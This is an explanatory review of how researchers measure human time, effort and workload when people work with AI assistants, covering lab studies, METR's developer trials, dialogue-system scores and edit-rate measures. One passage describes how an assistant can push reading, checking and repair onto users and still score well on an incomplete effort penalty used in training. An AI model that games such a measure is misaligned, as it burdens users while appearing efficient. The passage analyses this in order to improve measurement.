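# Measuring Human Effort and Cognitive Cost in Human-AI Collaboration

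## What counts as human effort when working with an AI assistant?

In studies of people who work with AI assistants, human effort is the time, attention, mental work and physical input, such as typing and clicking, that a person puts into getting a result. An AI assistant is a program that drafts, codes, searches or plans on request. Most now run on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An assistant takes over part of a task but also adds new work, because someone has to explain the job, read the result and check that it is right.

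Some researchers measure this burden to find out whether a tool is worth using. Others build assistants and want a measure of effort that they can train a model to keep low. Both groups borrow their methods from older fields that disagree on what effort is, mainly the psychology of attention, the study of pilots and other equipment operators, research on search engines, and the linguistics of conversation.

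### One task, six activities

Suppose a teacher asks an AI assistant for a school trip budget. The teacher specifies the number of pupils, the city and the money available, waits, reads the draft, chooses between two hotels, checks the train fares on the railway's site, and corrects the total because the assistant used the adult fare. The software logs the messages and their times, and sometimes clicks and edits.

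| Activity | What a log usually records | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The message, its length, when it went out | Thinking before typing, abandoned drafts |
| Waiting | Seconds until the reply | Whether the person sat watching the screen |
| Reading | The length of the reply | How much of it the person read, and how hard it was to follow |
| Deciding | The option or approval clicked | The weighing of alternatives |
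| Checking | Very little | Opening a source, redoing a sum, asking a colleague |
| Repairing | Corrections sent as new messages | Fixes made in another program, errors the person puts up with |

Logs are best at recording the text exchanged in the chat window. Interaction cost is effort estimated from these logs by counting turns, words or tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Software can count tokens exactly, so they are a convenient proxy for the work of writing and reading.

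Silence is harder to interpret. Eleven minutes between a reply and the next message may be careful checking, or lunch.

### Demand, exertion, feeling and cost

Studies often use "effort" to mean four different things. The first is demand, which depends on the task and the tool. A forty-page reply, for example, demands more reading than a paragraph. Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. The second is the effort a person exerts, which may be much less than the task demands, since a reader can skim. The third is the effort a person feels, which researchers usually measure by asking. The fourth is cost, or what the person would give up to avoid the work. This does not have to match the effort they feel, since someone may find it exhausting to check a contract and still refuse to hand the job over.

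Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the subjective cost of effort in dollars. Their participants did a memory task called the *n*-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the person judges whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier, so a higher *n* makes the task more demanding. Twenty-five younger and 25 older adults practised the task and rated each level on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers workload on six scales. They then chose repeatedly between redoing the easiest level for a small payment and redoing a harder one for $2. The small payment went up or down after each choice until the two offers appealed equally, and the difference between the payments at that point was the cost of the extra effort. Younger adults would forgo $1.02 to do the one-back instead of the four-back, and older adults would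 forgo $1.60.

The younger and older groups gave the four-back similar effort ratings, averaging 15.5 and 14.8 on a scale from 0 to 21, even though one group would pay over 50% more than the other to avoid the task. The comparison is rough because people may use a rating scale differently.

In the same data, demand and exertion do not seem to rise together. From the three-back to the six-back, the younger adults' ratings of mental demand rose from 15.2 to 18.4. Their accuracy fell, but so did their average response time for correct answers, from 734 to 640 milliseconds. Anyone measuring effort by response time would therefore have scored the six-back as the easier task. The younger adults may have eased off once the task was beyond them, but the experiment was not designed to determine whether they did.

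### Fifty years without a definition

Research on search engines is closely related to research on assistants, since a searcher also types a request, reads, judges and tries again. McGregor, Azzopardi and Halvey (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Cost, Effort, and Load Research in Information Search*, screened 1,109 articles and analysed 91 that dealt with cost, effort or load. Only 38 defined any of the three. The 20 definitions of effort fell into five groups: time spent, number of actions, total work done, something a person does knowingly, and use of limited mental capacity.

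The measures were also inconsistent. Researchers used both task completion time and the NASA-TLX to measure cost in some studies, effort in others and load in still others. Effort questionnaires that researchers designed themselves used scales of five, seven, eleven or seventeen points. Elsewhere in the field, researchers treat time spent on a page as a sign of interest or satisfaction, so extra time can count as a burden in one study and a success in another.

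To bring some order, McGregor and colleagues proposed working definitions. Demand comes from the task, the system and the context. Load is the amount of a resource, such as working memory, in use at a given moment. Effort is the load on a person's internal resources added up over time, so if *L*(*t*) is the load at time *t*, the effort in a session of length *T* is the area under the curve:

*E* = ∫₀ᵀ *L*(*t*) d*t*

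Under this definition, a short, intense session and a long, easy one can require the same total effort, and the total does not show whether the person was overloaded at any point. Cost in this scheme covers external resources the person spends, such as time and money. It differs from the price people put on avoiding effort, which Westbrook and colleagues measured, and from interaction cost, which is an estimate of effort despite its name.

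The choice of measure matters because measures of effort do not always rise and fall together. McGregor (2026), in *Defining and Measuring Cost, Effort, and Load, within Information Seeking and Retrieval*, compared several measures by asking people recruited online to judge whether documents were relevant, new and useful. They rated their effort as they went and filled in the NASA-TLX at the end, while the software recorded clicks and time. In a replication with 199 participants, clicks and time had a moderate rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). Self-rated effort had a correlation below 0.2 with each of them. Neither clicks nor time had a significant relationship with the NASA-TLX scores.

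McGregor points out that participants had to click on a document to read it, which would explain the link between clicks and time. The task was artificial and gave people little freedom, so logs of real work may track effort better. Still, a researcher who had collected only the log would have seen clicks and time agree reasonably well and had no reason to doubt either measure.

### Joint effort, and who ends up doing it

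Counting effort is harder still in a conversation, where two parties do the work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued for a principle of least collaborative effort: partners in a conversation try to minimize their combined work, from the first attempt at a reference until both accept it. Older theories held that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will identify the thing meant.

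In one experiment, eight pairs of students sat on either side of a screen, each student with the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in the right order, and each pair did this six times. The pairs put in more effort early on to work out names for the figures, which they could then reuse. Directors used 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, but only 8 words and about one turn in the sixth. One director began with a long description of a person skating with two arms stuck out in front, and finished with "the ice skater". Matchers also did less work over time, asking for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

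In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divided the joint work of communicating into eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing a message, the addressee bears those of receiving and understanding it, and both bear the rest, which include delays, mistakes and repairs. Research on assistants tends to shorten the list to three: formulation (composing a message), reception (understanding one) and repair (correcting a misunderstanding). Waiting for the other party to finish counts as part of reception.

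Reducing one of these kinds of effort can increase another, and the medium affects by how much. People take more care over a letter than over a spoken remark because a misunderstanding by post is slow to fix. By the same reasoning, starting with a rough request may take the least effort when an assistant answers in seconds, but it could be a time-consuming mistake when the assistant works for an hour before replying.

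Two people in conversation share the effort. An AI assistant doesn't get tired or lose time, so nothing in the exchange itself stops it from shifting work to the user. A curt answer leaves the user to find the missing steps. A wrong guess spares the user a question but leaves them to discover the error later. A long, unsorted answer takes few words to request but a lot of reading. In each case, the assistant can look efficient on a measure that covers only part of the exchange, even though the total effort has increased.

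Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, scored sessions of people working with AI by the quality of the result relative to interaction cost. In higher-scoring sessions the assistant asked probing questions earlier, while in lower-scoring ones users did more of the clarifying, redirecting and repairing. The scoring method produces part of this pattern, because repair messages add tokens, which raise the cost and lower the score. But the pattern still suggests that an early question from the assistant can save effort overall, even though it looks like extra work for the user.

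Not everyone accepts that human partners minimise joint effort. Davies (2006) coded dialogues for the effort in each utterance and found more support for a principle of least *individual* effort, with speakers sparing themselves. The falling word counts in the figure-matching task are consistent with both principles, since they cover only the directors' words. The drop in matchers' questions fits the collaborative account better, though matchers who simply wanted less work would also want to ask fewer questions. If Davies is right, people push work onto their partners too, which gives even less reason to expect a fair division from an assistant that nobody designed to provide one. Under either principle, a measure of effort has to include the user's reading and repairing as well as the typing.

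What the measure includes matters more once developers use it in training. A training procedure assigns a number, called a reward, to something a model has done, such as a finished conversation, and then adjusts the model so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more common. Some developers subtract a penalty for the user's reading and writing from the reward. The assistant can then hand the user any work that the penalty leaves out without lowering its reward.

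The user in these training conversations is often a user simulator, a language model that plays the user while developers train or test an assistant. A simulator can hold far more conversations than volunteers would, but it doesn't use up attention as a person does, so developers have to infer from the transcript how much effort a person would have made.

### Effort that people want

Effort is not always a bad thing, although much laboratory evidence suggests that it is. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* reviews experiments in which people chose the less demanding option even when it took the same time and carried the same risk of error, and some accepted physical pain to avoid mental work.

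*Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* reasonably objects that in several of the best-known experiments, including the *n*-back study, working harder did not bring participants any closer to a goal. People at work usually have a goal. Even in the *n*-back study, some participants always picked the harder level. Participants who were more willing to do so tended to score higher on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, but that score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* links the same trait to an outright preference for the more demanding task.

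Motivation complicates the ratings in a similar way. McGregor's motivated participants reported the most effort and the highest workload, while the unmotivated ones reported the most frustration. A high effort score can therefore come from someone absorbed in the job, and in that case a designer who treated it as a complaint would be fixing the wrong thing.

People also learn through effort. Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, distinguishes the load from the difficulty of the material, the load from how it is presented, and germane load, which is the work of building the mental structures that make up knowledge. An assistant can spare a student the needless effort of reading a badly laid-out page, but if it also removes the germane load, the student may not learn the material. Counting minutes or tokens doesn't distinguish useful effort from needless effort. For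 example, a student who spends twenty minutes finding the flaw in an assistant's proof and another who spends twenty minutes fighting its formatting can leave logs of the same length.

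## How much of a person's time does an assistant take or save?

Researchers who use time to measure effort can time a task in several ways. Elapsed time runs from when a person starts the task until the result is ready. Active time covers only the minutes they spend working on it. Time per task is the share of elapsed or active time that a researcher assigns to one job, which is harder to determine when someone works on several jobs at once.

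Suppose a programmer could fix a bug alone in 45 minutes. With an assistant, they spend 5 minutes describing the bug, answer email for 40 minutes while the assistant works, and then spend 15 minutes checking the fix. The elapsed time is 60 minutes and the active time is 20. The assistant saves the programmer 25 minutes of work, but the fix is ready 15 minutes later than if they had worked alone.

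### What a fair comparison requires

To know how much time an assistant saved, a researcher needs to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Nobody can do a task for the first time twice, so researchers let chance decide which people, or which tasks, get the assistant, and then compare the averages:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A result of −20% means that the work took a fifth less time with AI.

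Random assignment gives a fair comparison of working time only if several other conditions are met. Researchers have to fix the tasks before assigning people to groups, because people with an assistant may otherwise pick different ones. Participants have to accept whichever group they are assigned to and finish the tasks they start. Researchers also have to measure how long both groups take to reach the same standard of work.

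*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the last condition with two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after 6 minutes without correcting the errors. If only time is measured, the careless analyst appears to do better. Lijo therefore wants studies to report the time saved together with the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

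Some headline speedups count only the model's working time. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than human experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper put GPT-5's speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Even a flawless model could not have exceeded 3.6 times in that workflow, because the review took more than a quarter of the time an expert needed to do the job.

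### Small tasks

Writing a request takes time, and on a small task it can take more time than the assistant saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies, recording their plans before collecting the data, with a combined sample of 2,691. They used 24 tasks that people can do alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a short text. Half were easy variants and half were harder ones.

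In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. A sample of 1,001 then did the tasks, each randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. The tasks took an average of 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds that could be due to chance. Participants predicted their unaided time fairly well, but they expected an AI-assisted task to take 43.3 seconds, about half the actual time.

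Yu and colleagues divided the time people spent with AI into three parts: writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading it. On average, prompting took 48.7 seconds and processing the reply took 37.6. These add up to the whole average time with AI, so any waiting must be included in one of them. Prompting took longer even though people copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions.

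On the easy variants, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. The effect varied widely between tasks. AI saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added 35 seconds to a question about what colour white and black make. The experiment required people in the AI group to send at least one prompt even when they already knew the answer, which makes AI look slower than it would be for someone who uses it selectively. People in the other group could not copy and paste, which may have slowed them down on the editing tasks.

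Participants also rated their effort on five questions from the NASA-TLX, each on a seven-point scale. AI saved almost no time, but it lowered the average effort rating by 0.62 points, from 2.36 to 1.74, and made 17 of the 24 tasks feel easier. Measuring time alone would have missed this benefit. Participants overestimated it too, expecting a drop of 0.90 points.

In the first study, where participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it on a task reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99), the opposite of the second study's result. People may turn to AI for tasks they find hard, so the second study, which assigned AI use at random, is better evidence of how AI affects effort.

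People also used AI more than expected: they used it on 47% of tasks, while other participants predicted that they themselves would use it on 33%. In the third study, participants who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may just be inertia, because the later tasks came immediately after the first two.

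### Experienced developers in early 2025

An assistant has more room to save time on longer work. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed 16 software developers on 246 real tasks for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers had spent an average of five years on the projects involved. All the projects were open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes.

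Each developer listed jobs that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. The developers reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes after another developer's review, and usually recorded their screens. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

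Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could predict fairly well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem shorter.

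The researchers labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time, and 74 recordings were good enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a somewhat larger share idle. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the assistant's output and 4% waiting for it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes opening social media while a prompt ran and staying long after it finished, though less so during the trial than in ordinary work. Measuring only the assistant's running time would miss most of such a detour, which elapsed time includes.

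The size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. Lijo re-analysed METR's public data and got either 19% or 24%, depending on whether the estimate was for a typical task or for total hours. The raw averages differ by 34%, but random assignment happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks. The data also provide little information about how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once, with or without AI. Lijo calculates that the results are compatible with AI having saved time on between 3% and 82% of tasks.

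Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this setting. The developers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left an assistant less to add. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. The Becker trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these experts down on familiar code without the experts noticing, but it did not test the tools that developers use now.

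### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The estimates that METR (2026) published from the two trials were:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
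| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well. Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the method. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others.

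Even among those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, and METR thinks the true saving was larger than its estimates.

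A re-analysis gives this explanation some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, so losing more such tasks would lower the average. But 12% is still far smaller than the speedup on a job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2, and the data cannot show how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the speedup from recent models as material, a stronger conclusion than the intervals alone support.

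The remaining problem is that tasks can overlap in time. By late 2025, many developers were using agents, which are assistants that carry out many steps without further instruction, and working on something else while the agents ran. If a developer supervises two jobs during the same hour and reports an hour for each, the trial records two hours of work instead of one. Recording half an hour for each gets the total right, but the even split is a guess about how the developer divided their attention.

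### Timing one person with several agents

Amy Deng at METR tried to avoid this problem by working from transcripts, the saved record of what a person and an agent wrote and did. Deng used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted only once, even if the person typed to several agents.

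The table applies this rule to an invented hour in which a programmer runs three agents.

| Time | What the programmer does | Active minutes | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Writes a request to each agent | 10 | 10 |
| 9:10–9:20 | Reads the first agent's plan | 10 | 0 |
| 9:20–9:30 | Replies to all three agents | 10 | 10 |
| 9:30–9:40 | Tests the third agent's code by hand | 10 | 0 |
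| 9:40–9:50 | Makes coffee while the agents run | 0 | 0 |
| 9:50–10:00 | Approves one result, then turns to email after three minutes | 3 | 10 |
| Total | | 43 | 30 |

Adding up the three sessions separately would give 70 minutes of work in a 60-minute hour, and counting shared windows once prevents that error. But the rule misses 20 minutes of reading and testing, because the programmer typed nothing to an agent in those windows. It counts nothing from 9:40 to 9:50, when the programmer was making coffee, but it would also have counted nothing if the programmer had sat watching the screen. It also counts a single approval at the end as ten minutes of work.

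Time spent switching between agents is even harder to detect. Before replying to the second agent, the programmer has to remember what it was doing and perhaps reread its last message. The method counts this time only when it falls in a window in which the programmer also types, and even then doesn't identify it as switching.

These errors carry over into the estimate of time saved. Deng's "time savings factor" divides the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent with it. If the three agents' work would have taken three hours by hand, the factor is 6 using the 30 minutes counted, but 4.2 using the 43 active minutes. The method can also overcount a person's time, because someone who types one short message every ten minutes appears to work without a break. Deng's heaviest user averaged 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code, which could mean very long days or many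 windows that were mostly empty.

Nobody observed how long the work would have taken without AI, so Deng had a language model estimate it from a summary of each transcript. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by staff, and were more often too high than too low. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but with only seven people, its effect is hard to separate from other differences in how they work.

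Deng treats the factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people with an agent take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) illustrates how this inflates the savings, using the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change, the old workload takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the spare time to make eight code changes instead of four. That new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes 8, which looks like a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two figures.

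The gap between how long work would take by hand and how much time an assistant saves widens when the assistant makes some jobs very quick. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long it would take to write the changes in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced changes that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours by hand. No engineer could have worked that long in a day, so the assistant didn't save all of that time. Epoch AI says that without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

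### Felt and measured savings in 2026

In METR's two trials of experienced developers, estimates ranged from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. Some trials of other work have measured larger savings. In one that Lijo cites, consultants were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. They were also faster on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, but they were more often wrong. People who use AI at work report much larger gains than these trials measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean two-thirds less time per task. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

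*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), another survey, reports that 69% of developers thought they spent less time overall on six development tasks. Those who answered both rounds also reported a shift towards verification. The early-2025 trial is a reason to doubt the size of such gains, since its participants overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. But the trial had 16 participants and tested older tools, so it would be a mistake to subtract that error from every later survey's results.

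A randomised trial outside programming measured a smaller gain. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written prompts into designs, with 50 designers and 50 product managers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm ran the sessions. Its moderators stopped the clock only after checking that a design matched the target, so participants couldn't save time by handing in careless work.

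Among participants who completed the tasks, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time. Product managers accounted for most of the gain. Designers had no significant time saving overall and were faster only on the most complex task. The 20% figure excludes people who did not finish, so if the tool affected who finished, the two groups were less comparable than random assignment had made them.

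A much smaller industry study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), had less favourable results. Two developers tried each of six tasks with an agent and two tried it without. On the first day, those with the agent took at least as long on every task as those without it, and finished only 3 of their 12 attempts within the time limit. With so few people, one unusually fast or slow developer could change the result.

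Time that one person saves can also become work for a colleague. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match, partly because code reviews took longer. A study that times only the person using the agent would leave out the extra review time.

The newest of these experiments avoids asking anyone to work without AI. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours of active time to make the same program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task stops people from holding back the jobs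 they would hate to do by hand, and giving everyone a capable model removes a reason to refuse to take part. But because nobody in the pilot worked without AI, the 1.8 measures the gain from a better assistant, not the time that either model saves compared with having none.

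## What do counts of turns, words and edits show?

The time a task takes doesn't show what the person had to do. Two people might each spend 20 minutes planning a trip with an assistant, one answering a couple of questions and the other correcting the same mistake six times. A record of the exchange shows the difference, and software can easily count its turns, words and edits. Long before large language models, researchers used such counts to test telephone systems that people talked to and to study translators who correct machine output.

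### Talking to a train timetable

In the 1990s, developers of telephone timetable services had to decide how often a system should check that it had recognized the caller's words correctly. One Italian system asked callers to confirm each detail, while another went straight to its next question and relied on callers to correct errors. In two sample calls about the same evening train from Torino to Milano, the first system took 23 utterances and the second took 10. The first system succeeded more often overall, but its developers had no way to tell whether that was worth calls twice as long.

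Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a score that weighs success against the costs of the dialogue:

performance = *α* · *N*(*κ*) − Σ *wᵢ* · *N*(*cᵢ*)

Success, *κ*, is how often the system and the caller exchanged the right information, corrected for lucky guesses:

*κ* = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each *cᵢ* is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of repairs. *N* converts each quantity to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, so that seconds and utterances share a scale. To set the weights *α* and *wᵢ*, researchers ask callers how satisfied they were, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the answers.

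Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The resulting formula gave repairs a weight of 0.78 and success a weight of 0.40. It excluded the number of utterances, which added little because long calls were mostly the ones with many repairs.

A study with real callers gives similar reason for caution about turn counts. Walker, Hindle and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, tested two versions of a system that read out email by phone. One led callers through a series of one-word choices, and the other let them make requests in full sentences. Twelve people did three tasks each. Callers took an average of 15.3 turns with the full-sentence version, 30% fewer than the 21.9 they took with the one-word version.

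Despite the saving, the two versions showed no significant difference in total time, overall satisfaction or how easily callers found their messages. Callers were more likely to complain that the flexible version was too slow, and it misunderstood them more often. When using it, they fell silent long enough to trigger a prompt about four times per call, compared with once for the other version, possibly because they didn't know what they could say. The turn count alone would have suggested a large benefit, although a sample of 12 could easily miss a modest one.

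*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied PARADISE to 80 calls to another train timetable system. Accurate speech recognition had a weight of 0.45 in predicting satisfaction, success 0.33 and elapsed time −0.14. Callers tended to be more satisfied with shorter calls, but speech recognition had about three times as much weight as elapsed time.

The method still works on today's assistants, but a recent application shows a weakness. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to judge whether a medical records program met privacy requirements. Across 32 dialogues, programmers were less satisfied when replies were wordier and when more turns supplied information. Nearly every turn supplied information, so the second result essentially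 means that people were less satisfied after longer conversations.

The formula did not include success. The programmers agreed with over 90% of the assistant's answers, although those answers often disagreed with the experts'. When judging whether a requirement was met, the assistant scored 0.38 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, another sample could produce different weights. But even in a larger study, weights based on satisfaction couldn't account for errors that users fail to notice.

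### Correcting a machine's draft

Fixing an assistant's draft is much like post-editing, the translator's job of correcting machine output. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) follows the translation researcher Hans Krings in dividing effort into temporal (time), technical (the physical work of changing the text) and cognitive (the thinking). Software can log the time and the changes but not the thinking, so researchers often look at pauses in typing instead.

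The standard count of changes is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. It compares the machine's version with a version that a person has corrected:

HTER = number of edits needed to get from one to the other ÷ number of words in the corrected version

Suppose a machine translates a 20-word contract clause and leaves out the word "not". Inserting it takes one edit, for an HTER of 0.05, but the translator may have to read both versions twice to notice the omission. A clause of the same length with four misspelt names has an HTER of 0.20, though the translator might fix them in a few seconds.

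Even in real data, the three kinds of effort do not change together. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), correcting machine output took 63% less time and 59% fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch. Translators also paused 63% less often, and although their average pause was 12% longer, their total pause time still fell a great deal. The longer pauses may mean that the machine output had taken care of the easy parts, leaving translators with the harder decisions.

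The amount of editing also depends on who is editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with specialists in language technology. The specialists' HTER was more than 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, which the study interprets as more effort. It also suggests that the translators were following post-editing guidelines, which often tell people to leave acceptable wording alone. If so, some of the specialists' extra edits were optional changes to wording that was already acceptable.

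### Putting a price on a conversation

Imai and colleagues adapted the PARADISE approach to people working with language models. They estimate interaction cost from the whole conversation:

*C* = user tokens + 0.5 × assistant tokens

User tokens represent the effort of formulation, and assistant tokens represent the effort of reception. Repair has no separate term because corrections already add tokens to the conversation. Assistant tokens count half as much as user tokens because people usually read faster than they write.

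Take two invented conversations:

| | User tokens | Assistant tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 3,000 | 400 + 1,500 = 1,900 |
| Ben | 900 | 1,000 | 900 + 500 = 1,400 |

Ana typed less than half as much as Ben, but her burden was higher on this measure because she had so much to read. If we counted only what users type, Ben's would be higher.

A lower weight on words read would also reverse the ranking. Ana and Ben are equal at a weight of 0.25, and below that Ana's conversation counts as less effort. If only time mattered, the weight would be about 0.17 for someone who reads six times as fast as they write. Careful checking slows reading and raises the weight, so no single number suits both a person skimming a packing list and a person going through a contract.

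The productivity score then sets cost against quality:

*P* = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost)

Each z-score compares a session with others on the same task. A session one standard deviation above average in quality and two above average in cost scores −1. PARADISE estimated its weights from users' satisfaction, but here the researchers fixed them, so one standard deviation of quality offsets one of cost.

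Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis with assistant tokens weighted from 0.5 to 2, with user tokens alone, and with turns instead of tokens. The rankings stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.70 between any two versions. This is only partly reassuring, because every version uses the same quality scores and the rankings would therefore agree to some extent even if the counts did not.

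Some of the data came from Collaborative Gym, a research platform where people and AI agents share a workspace. In 112 sessions they planned travel, in 69 they analysed data tables, and in 47 they wrote the "related work" section of a research paper, which surveys earlier studies. The main analyses exclude about 40 of these sessions, which ended without a finished result. The researchers also collected 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations and chart the result.

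A language model graded each result from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Its grades correlated with human grades at 0.68 and 0.74 in the two datasets, while the human graders' grades correlated with each other at 0.81.

### Equal quality at seventy times the cost

Among travel plans with the top grade, one took 854 weighted tokens and another took 60,324, about 70 times as many. These were the lowest and highest totals, yet the two sessions would look equally good from the finished plans alone.

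The figure compares the two most extreme sessions, so it does not describe a typical difference. Differences between the travel requests may also explain some of the gap, since a week in three cities takes more planning than a weekend in one. The user in the session with the higher effort estimate may also not have read everything the assistant wrote. But travel planning was not a special case, since effort also varied widely at equal quality in the other tasks.

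The relationship between extra conversation and the quality of the work varied by task. A positive correlation in the table's third column means that sessions with more conversation tended to produce better results, and a negative one means they tended to produce worse results.

| Task | Sessions | Quality and cost | Assistant's questions and productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related-work writing | 47 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
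| Travel planning | 83 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Data-table analysis | 61 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Visualisation | 42 | −0.48 | −0.05 |

A survey of earlier research can keep improving as the writer adds papers and refines the argument. In the visualisation task, the better sessions settled quickly on a hypothesis and a chart. A developer who trained an assistant with the same penalty per token on both tasks would discourage useful discussion in the survey task.

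These correlations do not show what would happen if someone cut a session short. A student whose code keeps failing will probably write more messages and also hand in a worse chart. The failing code causes both, and stopping after three messages would not fix the code.

### What users notice

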